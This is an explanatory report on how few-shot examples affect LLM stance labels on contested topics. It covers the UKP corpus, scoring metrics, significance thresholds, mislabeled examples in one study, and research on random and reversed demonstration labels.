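# Few-shot prompting for stance classification: how example sentences affect LLM labels on contested topics

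## What a few-shot stance prompt contains and how its labels are scored

A few-shot prompt contains instructions, a few solved cases and one unsolved case. A large language model, a program that continues text, answers the unsolved case by continuing the prompt. In stance classification, each case is a sentence from a dispute, and the answer is a label for the side the sentence supports. Researchers use these labels to study political opinion, public health debates and misinformation. Labelling by hand is slow, and Cruickshank and Ng (2023), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, tested language models as a way to reduce or replace it.

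In this report, an example is a sentence with its label, placed in the prompt to show the task. Other names for examples in the literature include demonstrations, exemplars and shots. The example set is all the examples in one prompt, regardless of order. A zero-shot prompt has instructions but no examples.

### A complete prompt

The prompt below has three examples, one per label. All four sentences are invented.

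```
Decide whether the last sentence is an argument for nuclear energy,
an argument against nuclear energy, or no argument.
Reply with one label only: For, Against, No argument.
```

Sentence: A single reactor can power a large city for decades
while emitting almost no carbon dioxide.
Label: For

Sentence: Spent fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and
people not yet born will have to guard it.
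Label: Against

Sentence: The plant's two cooling towers are visible from the motorway.
Label: No argument

Sentence: New reactors tend to open years late and cost far more
than their builders promised.
Label:
```

A careful human reader would answer Against, since delay and cost are reasons not to build. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design on eight disputes, also with one example per label. Its template puts the sentence to be labelled inside the question at the top, followed by the examples.

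*MoPrO-SD* (Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues, 2026) divides a stance prompt into six parts: the task, general guidelines (on sarcasm, for instance), a definition of each of the three labels, and the output format. The nuclear prompt has only the task and the output format, so its three example sentences have to show where one label stops and the next begins, which is hard to do with so few. A longer prompt can define the labels in words and include examples in the definitions.

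A program then has to find the label in the model's reply, which is not always just the label. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, searched each reply for the expected words and counted replies without them as invalid. When their smallest model labeled one collection of debates using one prompt, 4,785 of its 21,193 replies were invalid. Comparing prompts requires a fixed rule for invalid replies, because leaving them out of the count makes a bad prompt look better than it is.

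### What the examples change

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" their present meaning in its tests of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in an input of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), but stance researchers often use far fewer.

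In all these settings the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were. Fine-tuning is different: it trains the model further on labelled data and alters the weights. Examples in a prompt alter only the text from which the model predicts, an effect known as in-context learning. In symbols, the model draws its label from

$$P(y \mid I, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_K, y_K, x_{\text{new}})$$

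where $I$ is the instructions, $x_1$ to $x_K$ are the example sentences, $y_1$ to $y_K$ are their labels and $x_{\text{new}}$ is the sentence to classify. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) has the same expression without a separate term for instructions. Replace one example sentence, or swap two examples, and the condition to the right of the bar is a different one. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the probabilities will stay put.

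Researchers still understand only part of how a fixed network can behave as if it had just learned something. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a piece of algebra. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention step gathers information from the surrounding text into a vector for each token, and a feed-forward network then multiplies that vector by a weight matrix $W$. Call the vector $a$ when the examples are absent and $a + d$ when they are present. With the examples, the network computes $W(a + d)$. It would get exactly the same result without them if $W$ were replaced by $W + M$, where

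$$M = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}}$$

because $Ma = Wd$. So the examples have the effect of a very simple edit to the weights, one that the computer never actually makes and that differs from token to token. The identity holds for any text in the prompt, relevant or not. It explains how examples can matter without training, but it gives no assurance that they push the label in the right direction, and the experiments in the paper concern simple linear functions, not disputes.

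Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Recognition seems more likely for topics like abortion or gun control, because three example sentences can hardly teach a model the debate. They can, however, show it which labels to use and what to count as an argument.

### Labels depend on the target

Stance is a relation between a text and a target, the policy or claim that the text supports or opposes. Cruickshank and Ng point out that without a target there is no stance to classify. For means that the sentence supports the stated target, Against that it opposes it, and No argument that it does neither. Consider one invented sentence:

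> Background checks keep handguns away from people with violent convictions.

The sentence's label is For if the target is "gun control" and Against if the target is "gun access", even though its words and its author's opinion do not change.

Changing the target does not always reverse the label. Sabbaghan and colleagues use a collection of tweets with separate targets for banning guns and regulating guns. The sentence about background checks counts as For when the target is regulating guns, but it arguably makes no argument about banning them.

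Models can reverse the polarity of a target when they choose it themselves. Akash, Fahmy and Trabelsi (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?*, had models name the target of a text and then its stance. In one case the human-chosen target was "permit to carry gun", but GPT-4o produced "gun control", which is close in subject and opposite in polarity. GPT-3.5 produced the vaguer "guns", which preserved the direction of the stance. People also make this mistake. Both studies by Pietroń's group used the thesis "Gun access should be limited", so a For sentence favours limits. Yet when Pietroń and colleagues discuss For sentences that models labelled Against, they describe them as "pro-access". Writing out the full target in the prompt and repeating it in the results table would prevent most of this confusion.

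An argument's polarity also does not carry over from one topic to another. In *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021) noted that "innocent people will die" is usually an argument for gun control and against abortion.

These labels are easy to confuse with sentiment and neutrality. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text. "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), sounds negative but supports the policy. Many stance datasets have a third label, Neutral or None, for texts that take no side. The No argument label is broader because it also covers sentences that take a side without giving a reason, such as "I have never liked nuclear power".

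### The UKP corpus

The No argument label comes from the UKP corpus, which Stab, Miller and colleagues published in 2018 in *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources*. It holds 25,492 sentences from 400 internet texts, from essays to news, on eight topics that its makers drew at random from online lists of controversies. They defined an argument as a stretch of text with evidence or reasoning that someone could use to support or oppose the topic. The full counts, as Pietroń and colleagues reproduce them, are these:

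| Topic | For | Against | No argument | Total | Share No argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 680 | 822 | 2,427 | 3,929 | 62% |
| Cloning | 706 | 839 | 1,494 | 3,039 | 49% |
| Death penalty | 457 | 1,111 | 2,083 | 3,651 | 57% |
| Gun control | 787 | 665 | 1,889 | 3,341 | 57% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 587 | 626 | 1,262 | 2,475 | 51% |
| Minimum wage | 576 | 551 | 1,346 | 2,473 | 54% |
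| Nuclear energy | 606 | 852 | 2,118 | 3,576 | 59% |
| School uniforms | 545 | 729 | 1,734 | 3,008 | 58% |

Seven crowd workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, labelled the sentences independently, and two experts in argument mining also took part. Agreement is usually reported as a Cohen's kappa of 0.723. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected from chance alone. Cohen's version compares only two sets of labels, so the figure cannot describe agreement among the seven workers. Reuver and colleagues report a mean of 0.72 between experts and crowd, and the same between the two experts. Agreement between experts and crowd ranged from 0.576 on the death penalty to 0.889 on school uniforms. Despite the average of 0.72, careful people disagreed a good deal on some topics, and a model's score on those topics partly measures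 how well it matches one contestable reading.

### Scoring the labels

Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the model's label matches the human one. It is simple to interpret but can easily mislead on this corpus. A prompt that made the model answer "No argument" to every abortion sentence would be right on 2,427 of 3,929 sentences, an accuracy of 61.8%, while missing every argument.

Macro-F1 exposes the trick. For one label, let TP be the sentences that the model correctly gives that label, FP those that it wrongly gives the label, and FN those that deserve the label but get another. Then

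$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The lazy prompt scores 0 on For and 0 on Against. On No argument it scores 4,854/6,356, or 0.76. The average is 0.25.

Reuver and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on seven UKP topics and tested it on the eighth, using ten random starting points. In five of the ten runs, the model labeled every example from one topic "No argument", and its F1 on that topic fell below .50.

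Papers differ in which labels they average over. Sabbaghan and colleagues note that the official score of SemEval-2016, a competition on classifying the stance of tweets, averages over only the two labels that take a side, while they average over three. The lazy prompt would score 0 instead of 0.25 on the two-label version, so a comparison between papers should start by checking which version each one used.

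Both measures compare a model's labels with human labels, so neither shows whether two prompts produce the same labels. In the invented test below, prompts A and B could have the same instructions and differ only in their examples.

| Sentence | Human label | Prompt A | Prompt B | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | For | For | |
| 2 | For | No argument | For | yes |
| 3 | Against | Against | Against | |
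| 4 | Against | No argument | Against | yes |
| 5 | No argument | No argument | Against | yes |
| 6 | No argument | No argument | For | yes |
| 7 | No argument | No argument | No argument | |
| 8 | No argument | No argument | No argument | |
| 9 | No argument | No argument | No argument | |
| 10 | No argument | Against | Against | |

The model labels seven of the ten sentences correctly with either prompt, so accuracy is 70% for both. The flip rate, the share of sentences whose label changes between the two prompts, is 4 in 10. Macro-F1 differs, at 0.65 for A and 0.71 for B. This is because with A the model misses two of the four sentences that take a side and wrongly assigns a side to one other, while with B it finds all four but wrongly assigns a side to three others. Two prompts can also tie on macro-F1 and still produce different labels for many sentences.

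Kappa applies to the two prompts just as it does to two people:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.6. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, depends on how often each prompt yields each label. Prompt A gives For, Against and No argument in 10%, 20% and 70% of cases, and prompt B in 30%, 40% and 30%. Multiplying the two prompts' shares for each label and adding the products gives 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.21 = 0.32. Kappa is then 0.28/0.68, or 0.41, which is poor for two prompts with the same accuracy. The lazy abortion prompt would have a kappa of exactly 0 against the human labels.

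For someone who wants to describe a debate, the disagreement between two prompts' labels can matter more than the score. The labels from prompt A suggest that 30% of these sentences argue for a side, compared with 70% for prompt B and 40% for the human labels.

A label can flip between two runs of the same prompt because most models generate text partly at random. The flip rate between two different prompts therefore reflects the change in prompt only to the extent that it exceeds the flip rate between two runs of one prompt.

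### How many example sets there are

Someone who wants one abortion example per label can choose among 680 For sentences, 822 Against and 2,427 No argument. That makes

$$680 \times 822 \times 2{,}427 = 1{,}356{,}595{,}920$$

example sets, about 1.36 billion. Three examples can stand in six orders, so the number of different prompts is about 8.1 billion, before anyone changes a word of the instructions. With two examples per label there are some 229 quadrillion sets, each with 720 orders.

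Keeping test sentences out of the prompt shrinks the pool, but still leaves too many possible sets to test them all. The training portion that Reuver and colleagues list for abortion has 490 For, 591 Against and 1,746 No argument sentences, which allows about 506 million sets of one sentence per label. A study that tried a thousand of them would cover roughly one in 500,000. Pietroń and colleagues describe a single set for each topic, and results from one set cannot show how much they would change with another.

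Selection sensitivity is how much results change when the example set changes and the ordering rule stays fixed. Order sensitivity is how much they change when the same examples are rearranged. Many of the 1.36 billion example sets may well give nearly the same labels, but finding out requires testing several sets and several orders.

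## Whether to add examples at all

A researcher can choose from more than a billion possible example sets or use no examples at all. The obvious way to decide is to run the same instructions with and without examples and compare the scores. In 2025, Pietroń and colleagues did this for all eight UKP topics, and the prompt without examples scored higher in most of their comparisons.

### Five Llama models on eight disputes

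They tested five versions of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. The versions differ mainly in size. Three have 1, 3 and 8 billion weights (1B, 3B and 8B), and the other two, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, have 70 billion (70B). All five came out in 2024.

The researchers sampled 200 sentences per topic, a number set by their budget. In the zero-shot prompt, they asked the model whether a sentence was an argument for the topic, an argument against it, or no argument, and told it to return only one of the three labels. In the few-shot prompt, they added three labelled sentences, always in the order For, Against, No argument. Every model received the same three sentences for a given topic, so the study used eight example sets, one per topic.

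The table gives accuracy in percent, first without examples and then with them.

| Model | All eight topics | Abortion | Gun access | Nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 51.8 → 55.1 | 57.0 → 54.8 | 49.5 → 54.8 | 58.5 → 59.4 |
| Llama 3B | 61.4 → 57.6 | 57.0 → 51.8 | 60.5 → 50.3 | 58.5 → 65.5 |
| Llama 8B | 72.0 → 61.9 | 67.5 → 68.0 | 66.0 → 49.2 | 75.0 → 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6 → 75.1 | 72.0 → 74.6 | 73.0 → 70.1 | 75.5 → 71.6 |
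| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1 → 73.9 | 73.5 → 78.2 | 71.0 → 69.0 | 73.0 → 68.5 |

Only the 1B model did better overall with examples. The 8B model lost ten points overall and almost 17 on guns, where its labels then differed from the human labels on half the sentences. Both 70B models lost a little overall but gained on abortion, where Llama 3.3 rose from 73.5% to 78.2%. Across the five models and eight topics, the zero-shot prompt scored higher in 25 of 40 comparisons.

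The 1B model's gain is less impressive than it looks. With examples, it reached 55.1% accuracy, but always answering "No argument" would average about 56% over the eight topics, if the samples have the same mix of labels as the full corpus. The examples may have done little more than push the model towards that label, which is the most common one and also the last in the prompt. Macro-F1 would show whether that happened, but the few-shot results include only accuracy.

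### How large a difference has to be

A sample of 200 sentences is small enough for luck to produce sizeable differences. Suppose that two equally good prompts are each right with probability $p$, and that each labels its own $n$ sentences. The gap between their accuracies then has a standard error, a measure of its typical size from luck alone, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.73$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is 0.044, or 4.4 points. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so a difference has to reach roughly 9 points to be distinguishable from chance.

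Two of the 15 single-topic pairs in the table exceed the threshold, both on guns, where the 8B model fell by 16.8 points and the 3B model by 10.2. The 3B result only just exceeds it, because the threshold rises to 9.7 points at accuracies near 50%. The 8B model's fall of 8.5 points on nuclear energy is just short of the threshold. Llama 3.3's gain of 4.7 points on abortion, the largest gain from examples among the larger models, is about half the threshold.

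In the full set of 40 pairs, nine pass the threshold when it is calculated separately for each pair, compared with about two expected by chance. Eight of the nine are losses, and five of those are from the 8B model.

Each model's total covers about 1,600 sentences, which lowers the threshold to 3 or 3.5 points. The 8B model's loss far exceeds it, and the 3B model's loss of 3.8 points slightly exceeds it. The 1B model's gain of 3.3 points and the losses of both 70B models fall just short. Without the minimum wage, the one topic on which both 70B models clearly did worse with examples, their average loss shrinks to less than half a point. The study therefore gives little reason to expect three examples to help or hurt models of this size.

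These thresholds come from an unpaired test, which treats the two prompts as if they had labelled different sentences. Both labelled nearly the same ones, so a paired test, which counts only the sentences that exactly one prompt labelled correctly, would be more precise. Llama 3.3's gain on abortion, for example, amounts to about nine sentences in 200. That would be good evidence of an improvement if examples corrected ten labels and spoiled one, but it could easily be luck if they corrected 29 and spoiled 20. Pietroń and colleagues do not give these counts, so some differences that fail the unpaired test, such as the one on nuclear energy, might pass a paired one.

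The test sentences are only nearly the same because the few-shot scores seem to come from 197 sentences rather than 200. Each score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 197, and most are impossible with 200. Presumably the researchers removed the three examples from the test sample, which is good practice, though the paper does not mention it.

### One example set per topic

Even a difference too large for luck has two possible causes. Let $D_{t,s}$ be the change in a model's accuracy on topic $t$ when example set $s$ goes into the prompt. It splits into two parts:

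$$D_{t,s} = A_t + B_{t,s}$$

$A_t$ is the average change across all the example sets someone might have used, and $B_{t,s}$ is how much better or worse this particular set does than the average one. An experiment with one set measures only their sum. The 8B model's 16.8-point drop on guns could mean that examples in general hurt it on this topic, with $A_t$ near −17 and $B_{t,s}$ near zero. It could equally mean that the average set changes nothing and these three sentences are unusually bad. A larger test sample would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate the two terms.

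The particular sentences are a plausible cause of the change on guns, where the For and Against examples both oppose gun control. Testing ten sets of examples on the same topic would separate the two parts of the change. The mean change would estimate $A_t$, and the spread around it would show how much the choice of set matters.

The 8B model lost accuracy on seven of the eight topics. Each topic used different example sentences, so a single bad example cannot explain the model's poor total. But the same people chose all eight sets in the same way and put them into the same template. That template puts the sentence to be labelled first, so the prompt ends with an example that is already labelled, and a small model could fail to identify which sentence it should label. Nobody tested this by moving the sentence to be labelled to the end.

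Pietroń and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that three example sentences don't adequately represent the many arguments on a topic. They suggest choosing new examples for each test sentence. Unrepresentative examples would adequately explain why a prompt fails to improve, but they are a weaker explanation for a 17-point loss.

The five models are not five independent tests of a topic either, because they all saw the same set of examples. Their results do show that one set can have opposite effects on different models. With the abortion examples, the 3B model scored 5.2 points lower and Llama 3.3 scored 4.7 points higher, although neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

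### Examples and written definitions

The zero-shot prompt in the UKP experiment names the three labels without defining them, so the experiment doesn't compare examples with written definitions, the main alternative. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) tested definitions and examples together in *Navigating the Prompt Space*. Neither of their tasks is stance classification, so their results are only a guide to what might happen on contested topics.

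OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did two tasks. In one, they sorted the titles of bills in the US Congress into more than 20 policy areas. In the other, they labelled people's answers to a survey question about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. The researchers could add three things to a bare prompt: a description of each label, brief notes, and labelled examples. For bills, the notes covered cases that models tended to get wrong, such as abortion bills, which belong under civil rights, not health. For the survey, the only note was that about 75% of answers were neutral. There were two or three examples per policy area for bills and nine in total for the survey.

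Gunes and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these additions. The next table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding examples to the prompt, when the model labeled one text at a time.

| Model and task | Bare prompt | Prompt with label descriptions | Prompt with descriptions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bills | 68.9 → 69.7 | 75.4 → 74.6 | 75.8 → 76.2 |
| GPT-4o, survey | 72.4 → 89.3 | 88.1 → 87.3 | 87.3 → 88.6 |
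| Gemini, bills | 71.1 → 72.6 | 75.2 → 76.3 | 77.6 → 77.1 |
| Gemini, survey | 48.6 → 75.2 | 71.1 → 82.5 | 79.0 → 88.8 |

On the survey, examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 17 points when the prompt had nothing else, but lowered it slightly when the prompt already had label descriptions. The descriptions were two short sentences. They defined an answer as emotional if it contains an emotionally loaded word or phrase, and neutral if it only describes a problem or states a fact. That rule is hard to guess but easy to state, and GPT-4o did about equally well with either the rule or the examples. Examples raised Gemini's accuracy by almost ten points even when the prompt already had both descriptions and notes. On bills, examples never changed either model's accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

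Batching also raised Gemini's very low score with the bare prompt, even without examples. When the researchers put 300 survey answers into one prompt and asked for all the labels at once, accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 48.6% for one answer at a time. Adding examples to the batched prompt raised accuracy by another half a point. Perhaps the other answers, though unlabelled, showed the model what an ordinary answer looks like. But when the prompt included label descriptions, GPT-4o scored ten points lower with 300 answers at once than with one at a time.

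Like "emotional," "no argument" has a looser everyday meaning than the rule behind the human labels. The UKP corpus required an argument to include evidence or reasoning, but a prompt that gives only the label leaves this out. By analogy with the survey, a one-sentence definition might provide most of the benefit that examples could. The analogy is weakened, however, by the UKP experiment, which added examples to a prompt without definitions. Gunes and colleagues saw the largest gains in that condition, yet four of the five Llama models got worse.

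The number of examples may be part of the difference, since three sentences are very few. Gunes and colleagues cite Bosley's 2025 work on rating the quality of parliamentary debate, where performance improved markedly from no examples to a handful and levelled off at around 25 to 50. Bosley's task used an intricate coding scheme with several dimensions, so the model probably had more to learn from examples than it does when choosing among three labels.

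### Scored tweets about Biden and Trump

*Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) provides more favourable evidence on political stance. It measured stance towards Joe Biden and Donald Trump in tweets from around the 2020 US presidential election. Two people gave each tweet a score from −1 (hostile to the target) to 1 (supportive) rather than a label, and the model's task was to match the average of the two scores.

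The test set had 626 tweets by ordinary users, 126 of which mentioned both candidates. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o scored the tweets with several prompts. A plain stance prompt named the target and asked for a score, and a few-shot prompt added four tweets with their scores. In a third approach, the model explained its score, and the researchers gave that explanation back to it as an example. They also fine-tuned the models on 250 more hand-scored tweets per candidate.

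Griswold and colleagues conclude that the more elaborate prompts improved the untuned models' results, but less than fine-tuning did. GPT-4o needed little improvement. With the plain prompt, its scores already correlated with the human scores at 0.78, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

This result does not contradict the UKP experiment, because a score on a scale is less clearly defined than a label. The label "Against" needs no calibration, but the instruction to score from −1 to 1 does not specify whether mild irritation with Biden is −0.2 or −0.6, and four scored tweets give the model some idea. Correlation also measures something different from accuracy. If a model scored every tweet 0.3 too high, its correlation would not change, but many mildly hostile tweets would cross zero and count as supportive. An improvement in correlation therefore cannot be converted into points of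 accuracy on For and Against.

Labelling four examples takes much less work than labelling 250, but someone who has already hand-labelled 250 texts on one target can get better results by fine-tuning a model on them than by putting four of them in a prompt.

### Newer models without examples

When Pietroń and colleagues repeated their study in 2026 with newer models, they dropped the few-shot test. Their new prompts vary the wording and the answer format, and one asks for step-by-step reasoning, but none contains an example. The zero-shot results on UKP, averaged over four prompts and eight topics, show how much is left for examples to improve:

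| Model | Zero-shot accuracy on UKP (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5 |
| Llama 8B | 65.4 |
| Llama 3B | 53.5 |
| Llama 1B | 37.3 |

GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship model when it came out in December 2025, and the two gpt-oss models are ones that OpenAI lets anyone download.

GPT-5.2's 78.0% is not directly comparable with the 73.9% that Llama 3.3 reached with examples in 2025, because the two studies used different samples. The 2026 scores come from at least 2,000 sentences per topic, ten times as many as before, and average over four prompts, whereas the few-shot experiment used one. Llama 3.3's zero-shot average over four prompts fell from 74.9% in the first study to 72.5% in the second, so a gap of a few points between the studies may have nothing to do with the model or the examples.

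The larger samples would suit a new few-shot test. At 2,000 sentences per prompt, the unpaired threshold falls from about 9 points to less than 3, so a gain like the 4.7 points on abortion would clearly exceed it.

The 2026 results also show how much zero-shot accuracy depends on the prompt's wording. On guns, the 3B model's accuracy ranged from 36.9% to 61.1% across the four zero-shot prompts. In 2025, adding examples had changed the same model's accuracy on that topic by ten points. Someone who started from the worst of the four wordings could easily conclude that examples help and miss the larger gain from rewording the question.

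Asking a model to reason can also help more than examples did. Llama 3.3 answers directly by default, but when prompted to work step by step, it reached 76.8% on UKP, about four points above its zero-shot average. GPT-5.2 and the gpt-oss models have such reasoning built in. All the few-shot results above come from older models without it, so they are weak evidence about whether examples would help or hurt a current reasoning model.

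Newer models still make a kind of error that examples might correct. The most common mistake in the 2026 study was labelling a No argument sentence as an argument, and GPT-5.2 was among the models most prone to it. On the death penalty, 43.2% of all errors by three leading models were No argument sentences labelled Against. One of these sentences only described how death-penalty laws had changed since the early 1970s. An example like this, which is on topic but makes no case for either side, could show a model what the human labellers counted as an argument. The 2025 prompts were not really a test of this, because several of their No argument examples had nothing to do with the topic.

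### When examples are worth trying

Examples are most promising when a model keeps misplacing the boundary between labels even though the instructions define the labels and state the target. Definitions come first because they are short and because, on the survey task, GPT-4o gained nothing from examples once it had definitions. The errors that remain on a development set, which consists of hand-labelled sentences kept apart from the test sentences, then show whether there is still a convention to teach. If the model labels purely descriptive sentences Against, examples may help. There is less reason to expect three examples to help if the model is missing irony or misreading a double negative.

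Adding examples calls for more caution with small models, given what happened to Llama 8B. Examples are more useful when the task has an unusual scale or an elaborate coding scheme. If a researcher has several hundred labelled sentences on a single target and can fine-tune a model, fine-tuning is probably a better use of those sentences than putting them in a prompt.

The development set also has to be large enough to reveal the effect. Distinguishing a five-point difference from noise at around 73% accuracy takes about 600 sentences in an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison needs only about 230 if exactly one of the two prompts is right on 15% of the sentences. It is worth putting some of that effort into testing several example sets, because a single set can fail for reasons specific to that set.

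With 50 labelled sentences, the unpaired threshold is about 17 points, so even the 8B model's sharp drop on guns would have looked like chance. A researcher with so few labels cannot tell a helpful example set from a harmful one and is safer using a well-worded zero-shot prompt.

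## Checking the example labels, and what a wrong one does

Some example sets contain a wrong label. Pietroń and colleagues printed all 24 sentences from their 2025 few-shot test, three per topic, so anyone can look for mistakes. The table paraphrases the 16 sentences labeled For or Against.

| Topic | Example with the label For | Example with the label Against |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | The real choice is between safe, legal abortion and the dangerous, illegal kind | Killing a child is evil, even to save the mother |
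| Cloning | "These alternatives" avoid the ethical problems of using human embryos and have worked better | A senator argues that cloning is too unreliable |
| Death penalty | In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that the punishment does not always violate the Constitution | Opponents of retribution think killing is as wrong for society as for an individual |
| Gun control | Public shootings with several victims fell by 84% when states passed concealed-carry laws | Education is the answer, and harsher gun laws are unnecessary |
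| Marijuana | Eight people or groups submitted arguments for an act to regulate and tax marijuana | "She likens it to making alcohol or cigarettes ten times stronger" |
| Minimum wage | Milton Friedman called "them" a form of discrimination against low-skilled workers | It is untrue that the typical minimum-wage worker is a student earning pocket money |
| Nuclear energy | Fossil fuels get large subsidies and do not have to pay for their emissions | Long shutdowns of US reactors are evidence of poor safety practices |
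| School uniforms | Supporters think uniforms spare poorer pupils the pressure to keep up | Growing children are a captive market for makers of school clothes |

About seven of the 16 example sentences clearly fit their labels. Four seem to argue for the opposite side, and the rest either give no reason or depend on missing text.

Both gun examples oppose gun control, but one is labeled For and the other Against, so one label is wrong. Which one depends on the target, and the study lists the examples under "gun control" but uses "gun access" in its results. If the target is gun control, the concealed-carry sentence should be labeled Against. If it is gun access, the sentence about harsher laws should be labeled For.

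Both minimum-wage labels look reversed. The example labeled For mentions Friedman, an economist who opposed minimum wages, and criticizes them as discrimination. The example labeled Against rebuts a common argument against raising the minimum wage, that the people earning it are mostly teenagers who hardly need the money. The labels may come from the original corpus, or someone may have swapped them while assembling the prompt. Looking up the two sentences in the corpus would show which.

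The cloning example labeled For is praise for alternatives, probably ways of obtaining stem cells without cloned embryos, so it reads as an argument against cloning. The nuclear energy example labeled For is a complaint about fossil-fuel subsidies with no stated conclusion, and it could support wind farms as easily as nuclear energy. The marijuana example labeled For reports that people submitted arguments but doesn't give any of them, so by the corpus's definition it should be labeled No argument. In the uniforms example, "school clothes" could mean uniforms or the ordinary clothes that uniforms would replace, and the two readings lead to opposite labels.

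### The fall on the minimum wage

The minimum wage is also the topic where examples reduced the two largest models' accuracy the most. The table gives accuracy in percent without and then with the three examples, and includes cloning for comparison.

| Model | Minimum wage | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 46.0 → 50.3 | 51.0 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3B | 68.5 → 59.4 | 59.0 → 62.4 |
| Llama 8B | 75.5 → 65.5 | 78.0 → 62.4 |
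| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 → 71.1 | 80.0 → 82.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 → 64.0 | 82.0 → 80.7 |

Llama 3.3 lost 16 points on the minimum wage, about 3.6 standard errors. Its next largest loss on any topic was 4.5 points. The reversed labels are an obvious possible cause, but Pietroń and colleagues do not make this connection and instead attribute the weak few-shot results to unrepresentative examples. The link is an inference from their printed sentences and scores, based on one topic and made after the scores were known.

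The cloning topic helps test this explanation. Its example labeled "For" also seems to argue for the other side, yet Llama 3.3 lost 1.3 points there and Llama 3.1 gained 2.7. On guns, where one label must be wrong, the two models lost 2.0 and 2.9 points. All these changes are well within chance, so a single wrong label does not seem to have hurt these models much.

If the labels caused the fall on the minimum wage, it was probably because both were wrong in a consistent way, so the examples taught the reverse of the correct rule for which side gets which label. On guns and cloning, the two example sentences take the same side but have opposite labels, so they teach no such rule. This distinction fits the scores of both 70B models, though with only three topics it is easy to find one that fits. It does not fit the 8B model, which lost more on cloning than on the minimum wage.

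The models' saved answers could provide a first check without another run. A 16-point loss is about 32 sentences in a sample of 197. If the sample resembles the full corpus, about 90 of the 197 take a side. If the reversed labels caused the loss, most of the new errors should mix up For and Against. If most of them mix up arguments and No argument, the cause is more likely to be something else.

The decisive experiment is to correct the two labels and rerun the prompt. The minimum wage prompt suits this well because swapping its labels still leaves one example per label, and the sentences stay the same. In the gun and cloning prompts, correcting the wrong label would leave two examples for one side and none for the other, so the researcher would also need a new sentence.

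The original prompt lists For first, then Against. Swapping the labels in place would reverse that order, so a second corrected prompt should also swap the positions of the two example sentences to restore it. If both corrected prompts bring Llama 3.3 back to about 80%, the labels caused the loss. If both stay near 64%, the example sentences or the template caused it. With the 2,000 minimum-wage sentences that the team used in 2026, the experiment would take 8,000 short queries per model, because it tests four prompts: one without examples, the original few-shot prompt and the two corrected ones.

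### What a model can take from an example

A wrong label makes only part of an example misleading. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four things that a model could learn from examples. In the invented nuclear prompt, the sentence about a reactor powering a large city had the label For. Together with the other examples, it shows which labels exist. It also shows the format, in which a label follows each sentence, and the kind of text to expect, here single sentences from a public debate. Finally, it shows that a sentence like this one gets the label For. If someone changes the label to Against, that pairing is wrong, but the model can still learn the rest.

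Min and colleagues used 26 datasets to test how much each part matters. Most of the datasets were for tasks other than stance, such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and normally put 16 examples in each prompt. In one condition, they replaced the correct labels with ones drawn at random from the same list of possible labels.

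Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Examples whose labels were all wrong still usually worked better than no examples, although they lowered GPT-J's classification score by nearly 10 points.

Changing other parts of the examples often hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most configurations. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that these models got little of their benefit from correct pairings of text and label, which for a time made checking example labels seem almost pointless.

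### Random labels and reversed labels

A year later, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them. They used six two-label tasks, including sentiment and hate speech classification, with 16 examples per label in each prompt. They flipped a growing share of the example labels but left the correct answers for the test sentences unchanged, so a model that followed the examples would fall below 50% accuracy once more than half were flipped.

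Flipping every example label barely changed the accuracy of small models, but large ones often followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. GPT-3, the largest model in the earlier study, fell only to about the level of guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) has similar results for Llama and Falcon models over 100 runs per condition. When a model did better than guessing with correct labels, flipping them usually made its performance significantly worse.

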